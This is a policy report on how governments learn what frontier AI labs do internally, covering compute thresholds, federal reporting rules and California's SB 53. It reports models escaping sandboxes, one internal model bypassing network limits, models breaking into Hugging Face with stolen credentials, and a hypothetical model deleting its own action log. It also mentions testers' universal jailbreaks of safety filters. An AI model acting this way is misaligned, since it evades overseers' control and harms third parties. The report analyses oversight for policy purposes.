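# What governments know about activity inside frontier AI labs

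## Which activities are at issue and how a government can learn of them

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also test these models and use them in their own research. Much of this work happens before any customer sees a product, and some of it never leads to one. Governments have reasons to follow this work, but the companies hold most of the information about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concluded that officials generally cannot tell which systems a developer runs for itself, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules.

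One reason for concern is accidents, which can happen well before release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Another is theft. A thief needs only a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a government that never knew of the model cannot know what was stolen. A third is misuse, by customers after release or by staff before it. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could steer an internal system towards harmful ends, on purpose or through a badly written instruction. The most far-reaching concern is that a few people inside a company could use a model well ahead of anything public for their own ends. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should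 Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include this concentration of power among the risks of internal use.

### One model from plan to release

The history of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, shows the stages and what an official might want to know at each.

A developer first plans a training run, the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. It decides how large the run will be and secures the chips, building and electricity. At this point a government would want to know that a run is coming, where and when it will happen, and how large it will be. OpenAI said that its training run for Astra was its largest to date and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the computing) at its Stargate site in Texas. Axios reported this in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)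 on the day of the model's release, after the run had ended.

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor and treats most other methods as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. Post-training shapes the model for use, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a test. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. An official would therefore want to know how much computation the run used, who or what supervised it, and whether anything went wrong.

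Developers learn what their models can do by testing them. CNA reported in *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* that OpenAI's internal tests showed Astra to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model. In early August, about four weeks before Astra's release, the company paused some internal work on the model because of its skill at cybersecurity tasks. The public learned of the pause because OpenAI announced it, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). A government would probably most like to have the results of such tests, including the bad ones, and enough detail about the method to judge how hard the testers tried.

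The next activity, which often overlaps with testing, is internal deployment, where the developer uses the model for its own work before release or without releasing it at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, assumes that the most advanced systems will be at work inside the companies before anyone else can use them. The systems used inside may also be less restrained. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or start training runs, which no public chatbot has. OpenAI reports in its own safety documentation that for Astra it tightened isolation, encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. It also says the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test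 of whether it acts as its developers intend, before staff could use it.

Charnock and colleagues list questions for this stage, including what tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering (from seconds to days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how many employees have access, and whether the company has tried to fool its own monitoring. They count any model that does privileged tasks inside the developer, such as AI research or maintenance of core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Kwon and Casper, by contrast, define internal deployment as use by the developing organisation alone. The difference matters because an official who asks only about unreleased models will miss a public model that has far wider permissions inside the company than outside it.

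Internal deployment also lacks a clear starting date. A lab can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, so a rule that takes effect "on deployment" may have no clear trigger.

Release is the stage that outsiders can see. Once a model is out, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare their own models with it, all without the developer's help. A government may still need to find out which customers get which version and with what safeguards (Astra, for example, went first to a limited set of organisations), but it no longer depends on one company for the answers.

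Some models are never released. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that development should be safe in either case but that for models shipped to users "we have an extremely high bar" (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If companies did stop releasing them, the most capable models would never reach the stage at which outsiders learn most.

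### Measuring a run: FLOP and compute thresholds

Most laws that single out training runs for attention do so by size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. If 100,000 chips each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure used for simplicity, together they would do 10²⁰ a second. They would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in under twelve days.

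A compute threshold is a number of this kind written into a rule. Developers whose training run exceeds it take on extra duties, such as testing or reporting. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this from a threshold for possessing a computing cluster, which applies to the owner regardless of how the cluster is used.

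Training compute works as a first filter because it is easy to measure and more of it has tended to produce more capable models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the method "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) ranks training compute below tested capabilities as a guide to danger, and capabilities are themselves only a rough guide.

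Compute thresholds also become less useful over time. In February 2025 *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had yet crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. By the sum above, a cluster of Astra's size passes that threshold in a fortnight. Developers are meanwhile learning to get more from each operation. In a personal comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a staff member of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, said that a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency, which a count of FLOP does not measure. A later model could therefore match an earlier one while staying under the threshold that the earlier one crossed. A government that relies on a threshold also usually depends on the developer to report passing it, because the exact count is in the developer's records.

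### Knowing a model and knowing a company

A government can know a lot about one model and little about the company that runs it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, tested GPT-6 Astra and found that, in simulation, it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model, an internal research model still in training, got round a restriction on its network access and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's article *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

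No test of Astra, however thorough, could have shown that the other model existed, that it was in training that day, or how long staff would take to stop it, because those are facts about the company. To learn such facts, an official needs a current list of the company's models and training runs, the permissions each model has, the people who can use it, and the record of what has gone wrong. The list goes out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper note that staff can keep adjusting an internal system on company data and can split it into variants, each of which develops separately from the version that someone assessed.

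### Four ways of knowing

Officials learn either kind of information in one of four ways: a law requires someone to tell them, someone tells them voluntarily, they test the model themselves, or they infer it from signs outside the company.

A company cannot simply decline a legal duty to disclose information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires large developers to provide, among other things, quarterly summaries of the risks they see in their own use of their models. But officials get only as much detail as the law requires. Kwon and Casper stress the word "summaries" because the underlying test data stay with the company.

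Developers can voluntarily disclose more than any law requires. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen, where lower is better. The logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 at a recent milestone. Developers normally keep such figures as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, found no equivalent from other companies. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart includes a point for its next, unreleased model. He also objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. The larger weakness is that OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and does not have to publish its next measurement.

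Information that a government has only because the developer supplied it, whether or not the developer was required to, is a self-report. A self-report may be accurate and complete, but the government has no other information to check it against. What an employee chooses to tell an official is not a self-report, because the company does not control what the employee says.

Testing lets officials learn about AI systems firsthand, and sometimes they find things the developer did not know. Charnock and colleagues describe cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Such tests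 require access before release, which in the United States has largely depended on the developer's consent. In June 2026 the US government was reportedly still urging Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*).

That leaves outside signs: chip purchases, new buildings, electricity demand, job advertisements and press reports. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but its power consumption does not reveal which model is running there or why. Press reports can come closer to showing this. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, published by IBTimes UK, reports that after Mills's article, which drew on more than two dozen sources, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called on Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority and wrote that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees.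 Casar was reacting to Mills's reporting, which relied on people she did not name.

These ways of knowing depend on one another, so officials cannot test a model they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 that would let officials request code, training data and model weights. Officials would first have to know which company had something worth requesting, and they would see no sign of a model used only inside the company. Regulators in other industries avoid this problem by getting information earlier. Nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before the trials begin. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that, without some such visibility, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model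 before officials knew it existed.

Companies have reasons to withhold information that go beyond self-interest. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosing a training run helps competitors and may push them to hurry, and that describing safeguards could help someone evade them. They propose publishing only outlines and giving regulators the details through secure channels. This seems right, but it depends on regulators being able to understand the details and keep them secret.

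### Who receives the information

The bodies on the receiving end differ a good deal in their powers:

- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, was formerly the US AI Safety Institute and by November 2026 had the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force on AI, set up in October 2026 under Jay Clayton.
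- The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' reports under SB 53.
- New York's Department of Financial Services houses the office with which large developers must register under the state's RAISE Act.
- The European Commission, the EU's executive, receives what the AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to submit.
- UK AISI tests models and has no law that compels developers to hand them over.

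Information does not always stay with the body that first obtains it. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article published by PBS News, reported in November 2026 that officials at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The public cannot easily find out what information these bodies hold. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

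## US federal reporting of training runs and computing clusters

The US federal government once required AI developers to report their training runs. President Biden introduced the requirement in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. As of December 2026, no federal rule requires developers to tell the government that they are planning a training run, carrying one out, or assembling the computers for one in the United States.

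### The duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set out the reporting duty. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself bind a private company, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. One provision lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, already used this provision to survey industries that matter to defence.

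The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what it called dual-use foundation models. The reports had to cover:

- training, whether under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what measures protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did about the findings.

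Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This part of the order did not require them to run such tests, so a company that had not tested for a danger had no results to report.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the order set provisional computing thresholds and told Commerce to replace and update them. For models, the threshold was more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in training, or more than 10²³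 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Computing clusters had a separate reporting threshold. It covered any cluster with machines in a single data centre, network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would pass the model threshold in under twelve days. When a developer rented its cluster, the owner would report the machines and the developer would report the training, and officials could compare the two reports.

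The order also directed Commerce, under emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act, to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information, verify their customers' identities, and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses from which they logged in. *House Document 118-75*, Biden's notice to Congress, also describes these as requirements about foreign users. They did not cover an American developer renting from an American provider.

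### What Commerce collected

The Commerce Department sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. According to an article on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review site, the government might be the first to know when OpenAI really began work on GPT-5.

The companies' answers are not public. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in which BIS proposed regular reports, says that BIS surveyed companies identified as developing or planning such models, but gives neither their names nor their number. The press release for the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*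 (2024), calls it a "pilot survey" and gives no results either. The Defense Production Act partly explains the lack of detail, because it forbids publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

In a September 2024 notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, a strange range for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. The range may reflect caution about confidential answers, or hardly any companies may have exceeded them yet. The same notice put the threshold above "all or virtually all models in use", so the survey may have gathered more information about plans and security arrangements than about finished runs. Commerce has also not disclosed whether it collected anything further before January 2025 or what it did with the answers afterwards.

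### The proposal for quarterly reports

The September 2024 proposal would have turned the survey into a regular reporting requirement. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

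BIS also changed some definitions. It counted fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as training, which would have covered some of the work developers do after pretraining. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models for a separate survey.

Under this timetable, a company that decided on 20 July to start a run at once would not have had to notify BIS until 15 October, or answer its questions until about a month later. By then, a cluster at the threshold could have passed 10²⁶ operations several times over. In practice, such a run would seldom have surprised BIS, because very large runs need clusters that take a long time to assemble, and the developer or the company renting it the clusters would have had to report those too. A more serious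 gap was that deploying a finished model internally did not trigger a notice, although BIS could have asked about it under a catch-all heading for safety and national security.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as unfinished in a November 2024 copy of its entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump's Executive Order 14148 then revoked Biden's order, as a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records, and this removed the instruction on which the proposal was based. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The Defense Production Act is a statute, which an executive order cannot repeal, so a later president could order a similar survey as long as Congress keeps the Act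 in force.

### Federal duties in December 2026

Trump's order on advanced AI, issued on 2 June 2026, did not restore the reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's provisions as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing or preclearance. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force called incident reporting a national security duty, but that demand concerns only things that go wrong. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of sanctions or compliance monitoring.

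Export controls come closest to a reporting duty. BIS previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips therefore seemed free to rent them in Southeast Asia, a practice that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide substantial computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).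 That is far fewer than the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for Astra.

The rule gives the government a lot of information, but little of it is about American frontier developers. Exporters must obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). So if an American developer equips a site in Malaysia, Commerce should learn about the chips from the exporter, but it will not learn what the developer trains on them. The rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States.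 An earlier rule, from January 2025, added reports on certain higher-risk customers, but these also concern chips (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025).

The 2023 instructions on rules for cloud companies were revoked with the rest of Biden's order, and there is no clear sign that the rules ever got past the proposal stage. Even if they had taken effect, they would have covered only foreign customers.

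Commerce has power over models it knows about. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of freedom-of-information requests from a non-profit group, says that the department cited export-control authority in a novel way and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers were already using both models, so officials did not need a report to know about them.

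Congress may still create a reporting duty. In late 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill had not passed by 1 December.

### The argument over reporting

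A government mainly gains time from reports on training plans. Officials who learn of a run six months ahead can prepare tests, ask, before the weights exist, how the developer will protect them from theft, and find out who is responsible. Reports from every large developer would also give officials an overview of the industry. BIS wrote in 2024 that the government needed to know how many companies were developing these models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so.

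Some supporters thought the proposal too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked for wider quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips (Chaudhry 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also asked for a way for staff and third parties to report voluntarily (*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*). Both groups wanted officials to depend less on what companies chose to put in their answers, which would have been the main source of information under the proposal.

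Opponents objected to the proposal's burden, its threat to trade secrets and its use of a defence law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, raised all three objections and asked for the proposal to be withdrawn. The objection about burden is weak on BIS's own figures. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. BIS could have asked open-ended questions, so the true figure might have been higher, but these companies spend billions on computing.

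Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies report, but it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. A single file of every developer's training plans and security measures would be an obvious target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The government could reduce the risk by collecting only the size, date and place of each run and having officials read the security details at the company.

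The legal objection concerns how much authority the Defense Production Act gives the government. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the use of a Cold War-era law for this purpose, and Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* raised constitutional questions about compelled disclosure. BIS replied, in effect, that military equipment would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether they were safe and secure. That is a plausible case for an industry survey but a less convincing one for an indefinite duty to report on safety. A dedicated law would avoid the problem and would be harder to undo than an executive order, which a new president can revoke on his first day.

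The remaining dispute is about using compute to decide what must be reported. Critics say that compute is a poor measure of danger, and Biden's order partly reflected this view by setting the threshold for models trained mainly on biological data a thousand times lower than the general one. A fixed threshold misses capable models that are trained efficiently, and as computing gets cheaper it covers more companies, including some whose models are unremarkable. BIS planned to deal with this by updating the thresholds, which works only if the agency keeps up with changes in the technology.

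These errors would be serious if crossing the threshold led to a ban or a costly licence. Where it leads to an email and a list of questions, the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only has to do some paperwork. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, which they cannot do with the results of capability tests. Any duty to give advance notice needs a trigger that can be estimated beforehand, and the realistic alternatives, such as the money spent or the number of chips reserved, are closely related to compute.

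Reporting based on a compute threshold still misses models that fall below it and everything that happens after training. An October 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. A count of operations cannot show this at any threshold.

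## State laws: California's SB 53 and the acts in New York and Illinois

No federal reporting duty is in force, so the main American laws that make frontier developers report on themselves come from the states. The first was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York also passed a law in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026.

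President Biden's order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 uses the same threshold to decide which companies have duties under the law. The state learns what these companies think of the risks from their models and, in some cases, what has gone wrong with the models, but the companies don't have to tell it about planned or current training runs.

### Who SB 53 covers

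The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by doing less pretraining and more post-training. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a big corporation cannot stay out of this second group by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with little revenue.

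SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short report when it releases a model. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

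The revenue test spares small companies, as the Legislature intended, but revenue is a poor measure of size in an industry where investors pay for training long before customers do. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would not have to give the state a framework or summaries of internal risk. As long as it released nothing, it would not have to publish a report either. It would only have to report incidents to the state, which could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so. The $500 million threshold came late in the bill's passage. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, an earlier version set the threshold at $100 million. That version would have covered more companies, but still not one without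 revenue.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model is covered, which they usually cannot do now. Only the Legislature can make the changes. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* questions whether the department can persuade the Legislature to keep the threshold up to date.

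### What developers have to publish

Much of what SB 53 requires goes on the company's website, where officials can read it along with everyone else.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

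The act sets no standard for any of this. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Once a company publishes its framework, though, it must comply with it and can be fined for a breach. Officials can therefore see what a company has promised and hold it to that, which also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little.

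The second public document is the transparency report, which a company must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Smaller developers have to include only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the safety document developers usually publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

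The due date for a transparency report depends on when the company "deploys" the model. The act defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A model used only inside the company therefore never needs a report, however capable it is and however many employees use it. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI cancelled, would need one only if OpenAI later offered it to customers.

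Companies may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's records. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no such right, so the office would presumably need an investigation or a lawsuit to see the full text.

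### What goes only to the state

Summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents go to Cal OES, the Governor's emergency-services office, and not to the public.

The summaries are SB 53's most direct provision for learning what happens inside a company before it releases a model. The Assembly committee explained in its analysis that transparency reports cover only released models, while "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment." An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use. The final version instead requires each large developer to send Cal OES a confidential summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing.

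The act sets no maximum interval between reports and does not let Cal OES reject a company's schedule. Even three months is a long time at the current pace of AI development. A company that filed at the end of each quarter could have reported a pause like OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 only after customers had the model.

The content of a summary also depends on the company. A large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its published framework must explain how it assesses that risk, but the developer decides how often and how thoroughly to do so. The act doesn't define "internal use". Its wording covers a company's use of any of its frontier models, so it should include a public model that has wider permissions inside the company.

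The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, worries that the quarterly filing will become a formality. Developers must file even when nothing has changed, and the state will learn something from the summaries only if Cal OES analyses and shares them. The act's confidentiality rules make sharing them hard.

### One report's path through Cal OES

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's engineers discover that a model has been deleting entries from its own action log during ordinary coding work, and the company decides this is a critical safety incident. The company has until 16 March, 15 days after the discovery, to tell Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the 15-day report to Cal OES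 would still be due afterwards.

The company files through an online portal, which Cal OES links to from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. On that page, Cal OES invites both developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The act does not require logs, test results or a description of the safeguards that failed. The company may amend the report if it learns more.

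Cal OES must review what developers send and may review reports from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries about internal use. The clause that allows forwarding lists incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries. It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES could show one to the federal model-testing centre, CAISI, whose staff would be better able to judge it.

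SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request government documents. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

The public gets its information from a yearly report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. The report must contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. The deleted log entries of March 2027 would appear as part of a total in the following year's report, at least ten months later. The act does not require the report to cover the internal-use summaries, or even count them. Because the act covers so few companies, Cal OES will find it hard to give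 details of an incident without revealing which company had it.

As of December 2026, Cal OES does not appear to have disclosed how many reports of either kind it has received, or from whom. Its portal page gives no figures. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She chairs the privacy committee that had reviewed the bill. The first yearly report may show whether companies have reported incidents, but a total of zero could mean that nothing reportable had happened, that companies read the definition of an incident narrowly, or that they had failed to file.

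California could also stop receiving incident reports directly. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal standards then counts as complying with the state's. Those standards need not require developers to report to California. This would save companies from filing twice, but Cal OES would have to rely on federal officials to pass on what they received. The act also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

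### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents is only as wide as the definition of one. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

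The act calls a risk catastrophic if it is significant, can be foreseen, and involves a frontier model playing a substantial part in more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or in more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

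Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a company has to report before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES unless the theft led to injury or a catastrophe. The duty to give notice within 24 hours has the same limit, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

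The Legislature narrowed the definition of an incident late in the process. The Assembly committee's analysis lists "reducing the scope of certain categories" of incident to those that actually cause harm among the changes made to address opposition. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The act's separate chapter on employees still uses a somewhat broader definition, which counts theft of model weights if it leads to property damage or loss, even with no injury, but that definition does not govern what companies must report to Cal OES.

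### Why the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was the first serious test of the definition. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He did not say which condition was missing in the remark Mission Local quotes, but most of the answer is in the text of the act.

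OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Even if they stole or accessed a frontier model's weights there, nobody is known to have died or been injured as a result.

The attack was too small to count as catastrophic harm under the act, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No account of the attack suggests harm close to either threshold. The conduct does match the act's description quite well, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

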